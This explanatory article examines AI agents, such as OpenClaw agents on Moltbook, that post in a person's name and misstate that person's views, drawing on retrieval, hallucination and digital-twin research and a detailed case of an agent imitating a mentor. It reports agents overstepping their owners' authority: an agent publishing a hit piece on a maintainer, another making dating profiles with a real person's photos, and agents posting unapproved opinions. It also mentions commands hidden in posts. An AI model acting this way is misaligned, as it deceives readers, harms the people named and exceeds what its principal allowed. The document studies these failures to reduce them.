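# AI agents that post on a person's behalf and misstate that person's views

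## What it means for an agent to post on someone's behalf

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can open files, search the web and send messages as well as produce text. Since early 2026 many people have run such agents on their own computers around the clock, and some let them publish online without checking each message first. A posting agent is one that writes and publishes in this way, on a schedule or in reply to others. Its principal is the person or organisation in whose name it posts, and its operator is whoever sets it up and runs it. The principal and operator are often, but not always, the same person. A posting agent sometimes publishes an opinion that its principal does not hold, written in the principal's own style.

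In an invented example, Ruth Okafor runs a housing charity and is known in her city for short, dry posts that open with a number and end with a jab at the council. She no longer has time to write them, so she sets up an agent, describes her style and gives it twenty old posts to copy. When a proposed rent cap is in the news, the agent publishes: "4,100 families on the waiting list. Cap the rents this year. Hold the workshop afterwards." Her followers recognise her voice, but Okafor opposes rent caps because she thinks one would shrink the supply of flats her clients depend on. She explained this at length to a council committee two years ago. The transcript is on the council's website, but she never gave the agent a copy.

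### What counts as a misstatement

Okafor's position on a question is what she would endorse at a given date if someone asked her directly. Her record is what she has said, written or decided, in a form the agent could look up. A misstatement is a statement presented as hers that contradicts her position. An unsupported attribution is a statement presented as hers that her record neither supports nor contradicts.

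A post can be both a misstatement and an unsupported attribution, because the first depends on what Okafor thinks and the second on what is on file. Suppose she had never mentioned rent caps to anyone, and the agent posted that she favours them. The post would be an unsupported attribution, and it would also be a misstatement if she would reject it when asked. If she did favour caps, the post would be accurate but still unsupported. Anyone with the record can see that the support is missing, but someone has to ask Okafor to find out whether the post is accurate.

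A hostile deepfake also attributes words to a person who never said them, but an outsider makes it deliberately and without permission. Okafor set up the agent herself, and nobody meant to deceive anyone. The distinction is less clear when an agent goes beyond what its user asked for. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an incident monitor entry, describes an agent that made dating profiles and chatted on behalf of its users, sometimes without their knowledge, and in at least one case used a real person's photos without permission. (The summary is AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution.) Using the photos is plainly impersonation. The users who didn't know the agent was acting for them are closer to Okafor's situation, though she had at least asked for posts.

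Misstating a person's views also differs from making an ordinary factual error. If a post gives the wrong number of families on the waiting list, anyone with the council's figures can correct it to 3,900. But a post that endorses rent caps in Okafor's name misstates Okafor's views if Okafor doesn't support them, even if every other claim in the post is true and rent caps are good policy.

A human may also secretly dictate a post and pass it off as the agent's. It then matters who that human was and whether they had any right to speak for the person the agent represents. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some humans appear to pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

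People also change their minds. If Okafor starts supporting rent caps in June, a March post against them was accurate when it went out, and it would be odd to call it a misstatement in hindsight. But if she started supporting them in March and the agent is still arguing against them in June, the June post is a misstatement because it contradicts her view at the time, even though everything in the record supports it.

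An agent can also do harm by publishing its own opinions, without misstating anyone else's. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, after he closed its proposed code change. The maintainer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), described the agent's ownership as unknown. The attack appeared under the agent's invented name, so readers had no person or organization to attribute it to.

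### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman observed in *Forms of Talk* (1981) that the words we speak are often not our own. His essay "Footing", first published in 1979 and reprinted in that book, separates three roles that the word "speaker" covers. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them and the sentiments they express, and the principal is the person whose position they state. In casual talk one person fills all three roles, but different people can fill them when a head of state makes an announcement. *Participation* (Goodwin 2004) gives this example, with the press secretary as animator, a speech writer as author, and the head of state as principal.

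Scholars define the last role, the principal, in two ways. EMCA Wiki, a reference site for researchers who study conversation, describes the principal as the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the utterance expresses. For Goodwin, the principal is the party socially responsible for what is said. Usually the same person fits both definitions, because the person whose beliefs are expressed also has to answer for them. Okafor fits only the second, because her followers will hold her responsible for the rent cap post, but she doesn't share the belief it expresses.

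Ghostwriting has always carried some of this risk. A ghostwriter is the author, and can badly misstate the client's views in a first draft. But the client normally reads the text before it goes out and strikes the sentence about rent caps. That review makes the ghostwriter's words the client's own. Plenty of politicians never see most of what their offices post, but their staff have usually sat in the meetings and can ask when unsure. A posting agent is both author and animator, and nobody reads the text before it posts. Any information about Okafor's views must already be in the model's input when it writes.

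### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Most of what the public has seen of posting agents comes from one piece of software and one website. The software, OpenClaw, is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and sends its questions to an outside language model such as Claude or ChatGPT. Peter Steinberger built it, and it first appeared in November 2025. It was earlier called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Users talk to it through messaging apps and can give it access to their email, calendar and documents. As Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, an agent can therefore learn a good deal about its owner from daily use, including from the topics the owner raises and the owner's corrections to its drafts.

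Moltbook, founded by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, opened on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht wanted a site like Reddit where only agents could post directly and humans could watch. Joining takes a few minutes. As Willison (2026) describes in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the owner sends the agent a link to a file of instructions, and the agent registers itself and sends back a claim link. The owner then posts a message on X, formerly Twitter, to prove ownership, which publicly ties the agent to the owner's X account.

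On 2 February, Moltbook displayed about 1.6 million registered agents, but Luo and colleagues found that only 20,894 of them had ever posted, and 17,745 of those had a linked X account. In a later and much larger collection, Garcia counted roughly 185,000 active agents and more than 4 million posts (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026). Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site (TechRadar, *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, 2026).

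Posts on Moltbook fit the definition of a misstatement only loosely, because agents there post under their own names and a careful reader would not take a bot's post as its owner's statement. But the agents are linked to real accounts, which encourages readers to infer that a post reflects its owner's views. The agents' tendency to resemble their owners, which Luo and colleagues found, strengthens that inference. The clear cases are posts sent from the person's own account, like Okafor's, and the same software can produce those too.

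### One posting cycle

A timer starts the cycle. OpenClaw's documentation describes an earlier design, called the heartbeat, in which the software ran the model every 30 minutes by default to work through a short checklist. The project has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, and according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup now creates a "Proactive check" that also runs every 30 minutes. By default, that check reports privately to the owner. Public posting begins when someone adds it to the list. Moltbook's sign-up instructions tell the agent to add a visit to the site, every four hours or more in the version Willison quoted and every 30 minutes in a copy on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons.

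Next the software assembles the text for the model. A language model keeps nothing between runs, so OpenClaw stores its instructions and notes as plain text files and adds some of them to this text each time. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files, and OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes the loading rules.

| File | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every normal run |
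| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji | Every normal run |
| USER.md | Who the user is, how to address them, stable preferences | Every normal run |
| MEMORY.md | A curated summary of lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner |
| Daily notes | Dated logs of what happened | When the model searches for them, or at the start of a fresh session |
| Speeches, essays, old email | Whatever the person has kept | When the model opens or searches for them |

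SOUL.md, the persona file, holds standing instructions on the agent's character and tone. It is automatically included in every normal run, unlike Okafor's committee testimony. The default version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, contains nothing about the user's views, but it tells the agent to "Have opinions" and to come back "with answers, not questions". The second instruction fits poorly with an agent's need to sometimes ask its principal before speaking. In a companion guide, OpenClaw recommends rewriting the file so that the agent stops hedging and commits to a take. These instructions probably make for a livelier assistant in a private chat. But the opinions belong to the agent's character, and the files give no rule for telling them apart from the principal's when the agent posts in the principal's name.

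An operator can write real positions into a persona file. The file for the agent MJ Rathbun, which The Shamblog later published, included an instruction to always support free speech and the First Amendment. The model still has to infer what a general commitment like that implies in a particular dispute. Okafor could prevent this one mistake by adding "I oppose rent caps", if she thought of it beforehand.

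USER.md looks like the more natural place for Okafor's views, and the agent may put some there. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default operating instructions, limits the file to 4,000 characters for preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects. Under the template, the agent is also supposed to keep only current entries and leave them undated, so if Okafor changes her mind without telling the agent, nothing in the file shows how old the entry is. MEMORY.md has more room, though the software cuts off any single file after 12,000 characters by default. The template also bars the agent from loading MEMORY.md in group chats and other shared settings. This protects her privacy, but it can also prevent the agent from seeing her past decisions when it writes to other people.

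The agent might also pick up her views from recent conversation. If she complained to it about rent caps on Monday, a Tuesday run in the same session could include the remark. But a long history is expensive to process, and OpenClaw's heartbeat settings offered a fresh session for each run, which cut the text from about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to between 2,000 and 5,000. A second setting dropped every workspace file except the checklist. An owner who turned on both to save money would have removed Monday's complaint, USER.md and the persona file.

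The agent then reads the feed. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, describes the Moltbook task as fetching the latest posts and engaging with them, with no human approving anything in real time. Irregular worries that a stranger could hide commands in a post. The feed could also influence the agent more subtly without any attacker, because on many runs it will be the only text in the model's context about the topic of the day, and strangers wrote all of it.

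Before writing, the model may search the stored notes and files and add the passages it finds to its input, a step called retrieval. This could give the model the committee transcript, provided that Okafor had saved a copy, the model ran a search, and the search found the right page. A request to write a punchy post about rents doesn't obviously require a search, and the model can write a fluent post with what it already has. Readers can't tell from the finished post whether the model skipped the search.

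Whether an agent asks before publishing depends partly on its instructions, and OpenClaw's defaults have changed. The earlier *AGENTS.md* told the agent to ask before sending any tweet or public post, and said that it was not its human's voice or proxy in group chats. The current template lets the agent freely send posts on the user's behalf if the user asked for them, and requires it to ask only before public actions nobody requested. That is sensible for a request like "post this for me", but with a standing request like Okafor's, it means she gave her approval once, on the day she set the agent up, before any of the posts existed.

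People disagree about why Okafor's agent misstated her views and how much that matters. One explanation is that the agent never read what she thinks, and would have done better with a fuller record and a proper search of it. Another is that the model acquired opinions in training, which fill gaps in the record and may override what it has read. A more sceptical view is that only Okafor can say what she thinks, since she may have no position on a new question until she takes one. Some people would keep the agent running anyway, because an imperfect stand-in can still be worth having if she would otherwise post nothing.

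## The first view: the agent has not read what the person thinks

The simplest explanation is that Okafor's agent got rent caps wrong because it had twenty of her old posts to imitate but no information about her views. If the software had given the model her committee testimony first, the model could easily have turned it into a short, dry post against the cap. On this view, agents misstate people's views because the software fails to find the relevant record, and they should do so less often as records get fuller and searches get better.

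### The persona loads every time, the record only sometimes

Much of the support for this view comes from OpenClaw's loading rules. OpenClaw always loads the persona file, but it loads documents like Okafor's testimony only if a search finds them. Her agent will therefore sound like her in every post, whether or not it has read the testimony.

Hermes Agent, a similar framework, separates the two in much the same way. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* advises owners to edit a SOUL.md file to change how the agent talks, and to tell the agent any fact they want it to remember. Hermes saves the fact and adds it to the model's standing instructions from the next session on. This would help Okafor only if she thought to mention rent caps before they came up.

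Giving a model a persona does not necessarily make it better informed. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested a similar case in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tried twelve personas on six models, and eight of the personas were experts, created with instructions such as "you are an expert in math". Expert personas raised the scores for writing and role-play. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and to 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a small model with no persona correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, counting only one of the 36 outcomes as too low. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine. Hu and colleagues suspect that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

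*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from nine models and 27 tasks. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in at least 78% of the tasks for every model. But irrelevant details about the persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered a model's score by almost 30 percentage points. Both teams tested open models much weaker than today's best, so the exact numbers may not hold for those. Still, neither result gives much reason to expect a persona to supply knowledge. Okafor's case is harder than either test because the exam facts were probably in the models' training data, while her view on rent caps may not have been.

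### Why a missing document goes unnoticed

A press officer with no briefing would probably realise they didn't know what Okafor thinks about rent caps, and would ring her. A language model works from the text in its input and patterns learned in training, and if nobody supplies a document, nothing in the input shows that it is missing.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models detect missing text poorly even under easy conditions. The researchers gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that accounts for both missed lines and false alarms. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems instead, the three models they tried found nearly all of them. They attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs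 the parts of its input against each other, because it can only pick out text that is there. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation. Newer models probably do better at this, but Okafor's agent has no complete copy to compare against.

If a standard file such as USER.md is missing, OpenClaw inserts a short marker in its place. It can do this because it has a fixed list of files to expect. Nobody has such a list of everything Okafor has ever said, so the software can't mark missing statements in the same way.

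Search can hide the gap further, because a typical search tool returns its best matches even when they are poor. If the agent looks up "rent cap" and the transcript isn't on file, it will still get several passages about rents, waiting lists and the council. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions with answers in Wikipedia, deleted the passages that contained each answer, and let agents search what remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer in only 0.4% to 2.3% of cases. They answered correctly from memory in 28% to 42%, depending on the model and the question set, and most of their other answers were wrong or hedged. When the agents tested made up an answer, 65% of the time it copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage.

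An incomplete record may be worse than none. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without retrieved documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer every question without documents, but only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident. These models are two years old, but the same problem could arise when someone gives an agent their posts and forgets to include their testimony.

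### Why the model guesses

A model that doesn't know the answer could say so, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training discourages this in two ways.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It picks up spelling easily because spelling follows rules, but it can only memorise birthdays, which follow none. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. An opinion that Okafor explained once, to a committee, resembles one of those birthdays, assuming the transcript was in the training text.

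Later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a weak guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.1 points on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences can also reward a plausible made-up answer over an admission of ignorance.

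OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two older models on a factual test. The first, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, which doesn't seem excessive for a false statement in a charity director's name. Suppose Okafor's agent has a 60% chance of guessing her view correctly. Under ordinary scoring, a guess earns 0.6 points on average, so the agent should post. With the deduction,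 a guess loses 3 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3), so the agent should stay silent.

Some developers have made progress in getting models to guess less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers, also measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. The lowest rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. But the benchmark tests recall, and a model that declines there may not decline after a search returns five irrelevant passages. A posting agent also has to post on a schedule and, if its owner kept OpenClaw's default persona, is instructed to have opinions.

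### A rough formula

Three quantities are enough for a simple model of how often this happens. Let R be the chance that the agent finds the relevant record. Let A be the chance that it abstains when it hasn't found the record, and G the chance that its guess is right when it doesn't abstain. A misstatement requires all three to go wrong:

misstatement rate = (1 − R)(1 − A)(1 − G)

If R = 0.8, A = 0.1 and G = 0.6, the rate is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 7.2%. Over 50 posts, the agent would find the record for 40 and miss it for 10. It would hold back one of those ten and guess at the other nine, getting 5.4 right and 3.6 wrong. Only the wrong guesses would upset Okafor, but the correct ones are also unsupported attributions, so on these numbers nearly one post in five is unsupported.

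The three values are illustrative, but published tests give some idea of the range. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared seven search methods on 51 questions about a document. In 4 to 15 of the failures, depending on the method, the passage the model needed never reached it. This puts R at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.7, the expected number of misstatements in 50 posts is 5.4, and at 0.9 it is 1.8. Setting A at 0.01, in line with what Chandradevan and colleagues measured for the two Claude models, raises the expected number only from 3.6 to about 4.

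G is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the person. An agent for someone with conventional opinions will guess well. Okafor runs a housing charity and opposes rent caps, which few people would predict from her job, so G may be close to zero on this question. The rate for questions like it would then be 18%. This is unfortunate because people probably follow her for her unexpected views.

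The formula leaves out cases where the agent finds a record but reports it incorrectly. Joren and colleagues found that even when the retrieved text contained enough to answer, models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that in five of the six agents it examined, failure to retrieve the evidence caused between 51.6% and 64.1% of the errors. The remaining errors came after the agent had the evidence. If posting agents had the same mix, the 3.6 misstatements would rise to between 5.6 and 7. Failed lookup would still be the larger cause, but by a modest margin.

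All six agents in the study used the same search engine, and the study attributes the retrieval failures to the queries the agents wrote. A better search engine won't help Okafor if her agent searches for "housing news" and never for "rent cap".

### The copy of Karen Watkins

The most detailed account of an agent speaking in someone's voice after a failed lookup is Sadki's *Be careful, Karen* (August 2026). Sadki built an agent that imitated Karen E. Watkins, a scholar of workplace learning who is president of the board of Sadki's foundation and has been Sadki's mentor since 2016. The build took three hours, during which Sadki was also chatting with the real Watkins. The agent could search the foundation's records and message archive. It gave advice privately rather than posting it, but it did make statements in Watkins's voice after consulting a record. This is a single case, and Sadki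 both built and scored the agent.

At 8:54 one Friday evening the copy told Sadki, in Watkins's gentle manner, that a document was still awaiting her signature. The signed document was already four weeks old and sat in the agent's own file system. Sadki also lists four false statements in the copy's first answer:

- It described part of the foundation's governance backwards, giving one role an authority it doesn't have.
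- It denied that a meeting had taken place.
- It misread an arrangement that it had seen only from outside.
- It reported that nobody had recorded a certain figure, although the foundation had done so weeks earlier.

It also opened by regretting a six-month silence between the two of them. They had spoken nine hours before.

The cause took ten minutes to find. The copy had searched Sadki's working notes, a task tracker and a few strategy documents, but had never opened the folder of meeting records. That folder contained the record of that day's call and the answers to three of the six questions the copy had set itself. The case closely resembles Okafor's transcript. In both, the answer existed, the agent had permission to read it, and the reply gave no sign that anything was missing.

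Sadki also blames the unopened folder for the signature claim, but the copy made that error by repeating an incorrect row from a list of commitments that nobody had updated. In the formula's terms, the agent found a record and reported it faithfully.

Sadki's first fix was a rule requiring the copy to read the meeting records before making any claim about decisions or commitments. For the next two turns, the copy kept searching and never replied. An older rule let it reuse a recent search, the new one required it to look again, and no instruction specified which took priority.

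Sadki later gave the copy ten test questions, each in a clean session, and scored the answers against 31 observable behaviours drawn from a study of how Watkins works. The questions included an overdue report, a weak claim about evidence and a conflict between friendship and duty. The third question tested accountability, the main purpose of the tool, and the copy failed it by raising no outstanding commitments. Every row in the commitments list was flagged as unchecked, and the copy had a firm rule against stating unchecked claims as fact. It abstained as intended, but from the outside this looked like incompetence, and Sadki at first suspected the design.

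Sadki then checked each row against the record, corrected two, and ran the third question again with the same model and code.

| Group of behaviours | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Accountability | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The copy now raised a real open commitment without prompting, and noted that the two of them had already discussed it twice. Sadki concludes that a machine with too little evidence looks just like one with poor judgement. The accountability result supports that, since the copy could hardly raise a commitment that its rules forbade it to mention. The listening result is harder to interpret because it rose by more, even though a list of commitments has no obvious connection to whether the copy paraphrases before advising. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one rerun can't separate the effect of the file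 from chance.

One of the ten questions concerned publication more directly. Sadki asked for an email to the board, in Watkins's voice and with her sign-off, saying that she had reviewed a proposal and supported it. He added that she was travelling and would approve anyway. The copy refused, saying that the board would be reading an approval she hadn't given. It then suggested what Sadki could send under his own name and what Watkins would need in order to reply quickly.

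This encouraging result suggests that a builder can make an agent decline a whole class of statements without improving its search. But the request made it fairly clear that Watkins had not approved anything, so the copy didn't have to notice this by itself. Nobody had told Okafor's agent that she hadn't endorsed the cap.

### What to change

If misstatements come from failed lookups, the first remedy is to decide in advance where the agent must look. Sadki wrote a checklist of things the copy has to find before it answers any question about the foundation, including what Watkins has said lately, which promises are outstanding and what decision is pending. A checklist for Okafor's agent might require it to search her testimony, speeches and past statements for the topic of every post. Given what happened to the copy, the checklist should also specify which rule takes priority when two conflict.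 If a posting agent does get stuck, it only misses a post, which is much less harmful than publishing a false one.

Sadki also made the copy name the file behind every fact. This rule makes errors quick to trace and exposes any sentence without a source, but the copy could have followed it and still cited the bad signature row. Another rule requires the copy to report a conflict between two files instead of choosing one. It might have caught the signature error if the copy had opened both the list and the signed document. For Okafor, this rule would matter most after a change of mind, when an old speech conflicts with a recent email.

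Sadki's other two rules are that the copy must report it as a finding when a promised document has left no trace, and that it must never present data from the web as the foundation's own. A posting agent needs something like the second of these rules even more than Sadki's adviser did, because it reads strangers' posts just before it writes.

An operator can also change what a failed search returns. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the irrelevant passages with a short message that the search had found nothing reliable and that the index might not hold the answer. Across Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open Qwen models, abstention rose from 24% to 84%. The larger Claude models mostly answered from memory despite the message. A standing instruction to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence worked better for them, but it only raised abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%. With that increase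 and the earlier values of R and G, the formula gives Okafor 3.3 misstatements in 50 posts instead of 3.9, a difference she would hardly notice.

The message also depends on the tool detecting its own failure, and in the main experiment the researchers supplied that information themselves. The most sensitive automatic detector they tried, on the smaller Qwen model, caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions but also blocked 28% to 36% of the answerable ones. That many false alarms would ruin a question-answering service, but they may be acceptable for a posting agent, because each one holds back a single post that Okafor could approve by hand.

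### What a fuller record leaves out

At 9:35 the same evening, Sadki asked the copy how to build better relationships with partners. It answered, "You lead with the gift. You never name the price," and cited several partnerships as examples of this fault. Sadki replied that it had misread every one. In one, the contact controlled no budget, and pressing for money would have ended the relationship. Another partnership belonged to a colleague, and a third was never about money. The copy had inferred the foundation's intentions from a tracker of what partners had signed.

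This failure differed from the one at 8:54 because the tracker recorded outcomes but nothing about strategy. The lookup explanation still partly applies, since the reasons were also missing from the record and Sadki could write them down for five partnerships in an evening. But people don't write down most of their reasons, often because nobody has asked for them. A larger archive might not help much either. Sadki notes that a Columbia University team found that richer descriptions of a person can push a copy towards the model's own defaults.

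An agent also doesn't always use the information it has on file. The commitments list included several of Watkins's own overdue items under their own heading. The scorecard included a point for raising them, as a senior person should, but the copy scored zero on it in all ten questions.

Okafor's transcript has the same limit as the tracker. She told the committee that a rent cap would shrink the supply of flats. If the council now proposed a cap that exempted every new building, the agent could quote the transcript accurately and name the file, but its post opposing the new cap might still misstate her view.

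## The second view: the model's own opinions replace the person's

Suppose that before each post, Okafor's agent reads the committee transcript and every speech she has made. It still has to guess what she thinks of a cap that exempts new buildings. On the second view, it uses the model default, the answer a language model gives when nobody has told it anything about the person. The default may also bias its answers even on questions the record covers, in which case more data would help less than the lookup explanation suggests.

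If the agent's errors were random, some of the 3.6 misstatements that the rough formula gave for 50 posts would be too friendly to the council and others too harsh. If the agent was defaulting to the model's own opinions, they would all lean the same way, and her followers might reasonably conclude that she had changed sides. Other people's agents would lean that way too if they ran on the same model.

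### Where a default comes from

In the first stage of training, a model only learns to imitate text. If someone asked it then whether a city should cap rents, its answer would reflect what people have written about rent caps, with prolific writers counting for more. The developer then trains the model on human ratings of its answers. The raters may disagree about rent caps, but their ratings all adjust the same model, so it learns to give answers that tend to please most of them. The developer's standing instructions can shift the answers further. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) list all three as possible sources of the opinions they found in digital twins, which are models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person. They did not measure how much each contributes.

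A model's own opinions can be very one-sided. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) describes models voting in virtual elections for several European countries. In one set of results, the model chose the left in 86% of German votes, never chose the right, and refused to choose in the other 14%. In Polish votes, it refused 93% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often or lean differently.

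A persona changes a model's wording more easily than its judgement, probably because a few samples of a person's writing show much more of their style than of their opinions.

Okafor's twenty old posts should have little effect even on a model that weighed evidence perfectly. If the model starts out 90% confident that the head of a housing charity supports rent caps, its odds are 9 to 1. Supporters and opponents of caps are about equally likely to joke about the council, so the twenty posts leave those odds unchanged. If one post also complains about red tape, and opponents are three times as likely as supporters to write that, the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the agent still posts in favour. The transcript would settle the question, because if an opponent is a thousand times as likely as a supporter to have given that testimony, the original 9 to 1 odds in favour become about 111 to 1 against.

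So if a model reads the transcript and still endorses the cap, it is giving its default too much weight. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) offers some evidence that this happens. In the study, models played individual members of the parliament. They leaned centre-left both in the votes they predicted and in how well they kept to a member's position when the researchers presented counterfactual debates. They followed the persona better when they wrote an open answer before picking an option, which is mildly encouraging for posts.

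### The Columbia mega-study

The largest test of whether personal data can overcome a model's default opinions began with an existing survey. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues released a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. More than half measured personality, and the rest covered reasoning, economic preferences, biases, purchases and demographics.

Peng and colleagues invited the same people back between April and June 2025 for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. They registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance, such as how likely someone was to share a particular headline or apply for a particular job. Each person's twin received that person's entire survey, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same new questions. The main runs used GPT-4.1. *Science Advances* has since published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just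 'funhouse mirrors'*.

The team scored each outcome with this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

The mean absolute deviation is the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, and the range is the distance from one end of the scale to the other. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

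| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with the full survey | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Twin with 14 demographic answers only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | about 0 |

Random answers score 63% on this accuracy measure because guesses on a scale get partial credit for being close, so a score of 75% does not mean that three answers out of four are right. On a seven-point scale, the model given the full survey misses by 1.5 points on average, which can turn a mild yes (5) into a slight no (3.5). The model given no personal data misses by 1.6. The full survey gets the model 32% of the way from random to perfect answers, compared with 28% for no personal data. The difference between the full survey and demographics alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

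People don't always repeat their own answers, so a twin can't be expected to match them perfectly. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains a common correction, which divides the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency when answering the same questions again. Toubia and colleagues' twins scored well by this measure in their first test, with 72% accuracy, or 88% of human consistency. But as Peng and colleagues point out, that test didn't compare the twins with simpler personas. If many people give the default answer, a model can score well without knowing anything about them.

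The correlations show whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. Personal data helped more here, though 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues illustrate how the correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs miss by one point on average, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. The right order is useful to a market researcher who wants to know which customers are keener, but much less useful to Okafor, whose followers read one post and take it as her view.

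The study offers a more direct sign of the default. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were 0.175 away from those of the model with no personal data, and 0.252 away from those of the people they represented. Caution could partly explain this, since a cautious forecaster with weak evidence would stay near a central guess while real people's answers vary widely. But the twins' average also differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. This is harder to explain without a default, because a good cautious forecaster would centre its guesses on the human average.

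The lookup explanation is partly right. Peng and colleagues gave the same survey data to a conventional machine-learning method and trained it on up to 650 people's answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of what the twins got wrong therefore couldn't have been predicted from the survey.

Survey answers also differ from posts. The researchers chose the topics and required an answer on a fixed scale, whereas a posting agent can often pick its subject, search for more material or say nothing. Because the questions were new, the study tested how twins extrapolate, which resembles the exemption for new buildings. It didn't test whether a twin would contradict something the person had plainly said.

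### What the five distortions would do to a post

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions, the most general of which they call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, so unusual or strong opinions tended to come out as ordinary ones. Okafor's flat opposition to the cap might become qualified support in a post.

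The full twins also gave stereotyped answers, which were closer to those of twins that had only demographic data than to the real person's. One of the 19 studies asked about government regulation of fees and surcharges, a topic close to rent caps. Liberal participants tended to favour regulation, but their twins exaggerated that support. An agent that knows Okafor runs a housing charity could make the same mistake about her, even if it has a lot of other information about her.

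Representation bias means that the twins were more accurate for some people than others, in this case those with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Okafor's education might make a twin fairly accurate, but the same software would probably write less faithful posts for a tenant organiser who left school at 16 and holds radical views.

The ideological biases don't fit neatly on a left-right scale. Twins were more likely than their humans to think that people can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more in favour of regulating fees. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising. If the council proposed to allocate flats by algorithm, an agent with these leanings might welcome the plan in the name of a director who distrusts it.

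The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with right answers, while people did not. An agent posting for Okafor could therefore confidently cite a study she has never read. Twins also tended to behave as published research predicts. In one study, prompts to think about accuracy made the twins better at choosing true headlines over false ones to share, as in an earlier experiment, but had no reliable effect on the people. An agent may likewise attribute to Okafor a reaction that research predicts but she doesn't have.

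### Detail that a model invents

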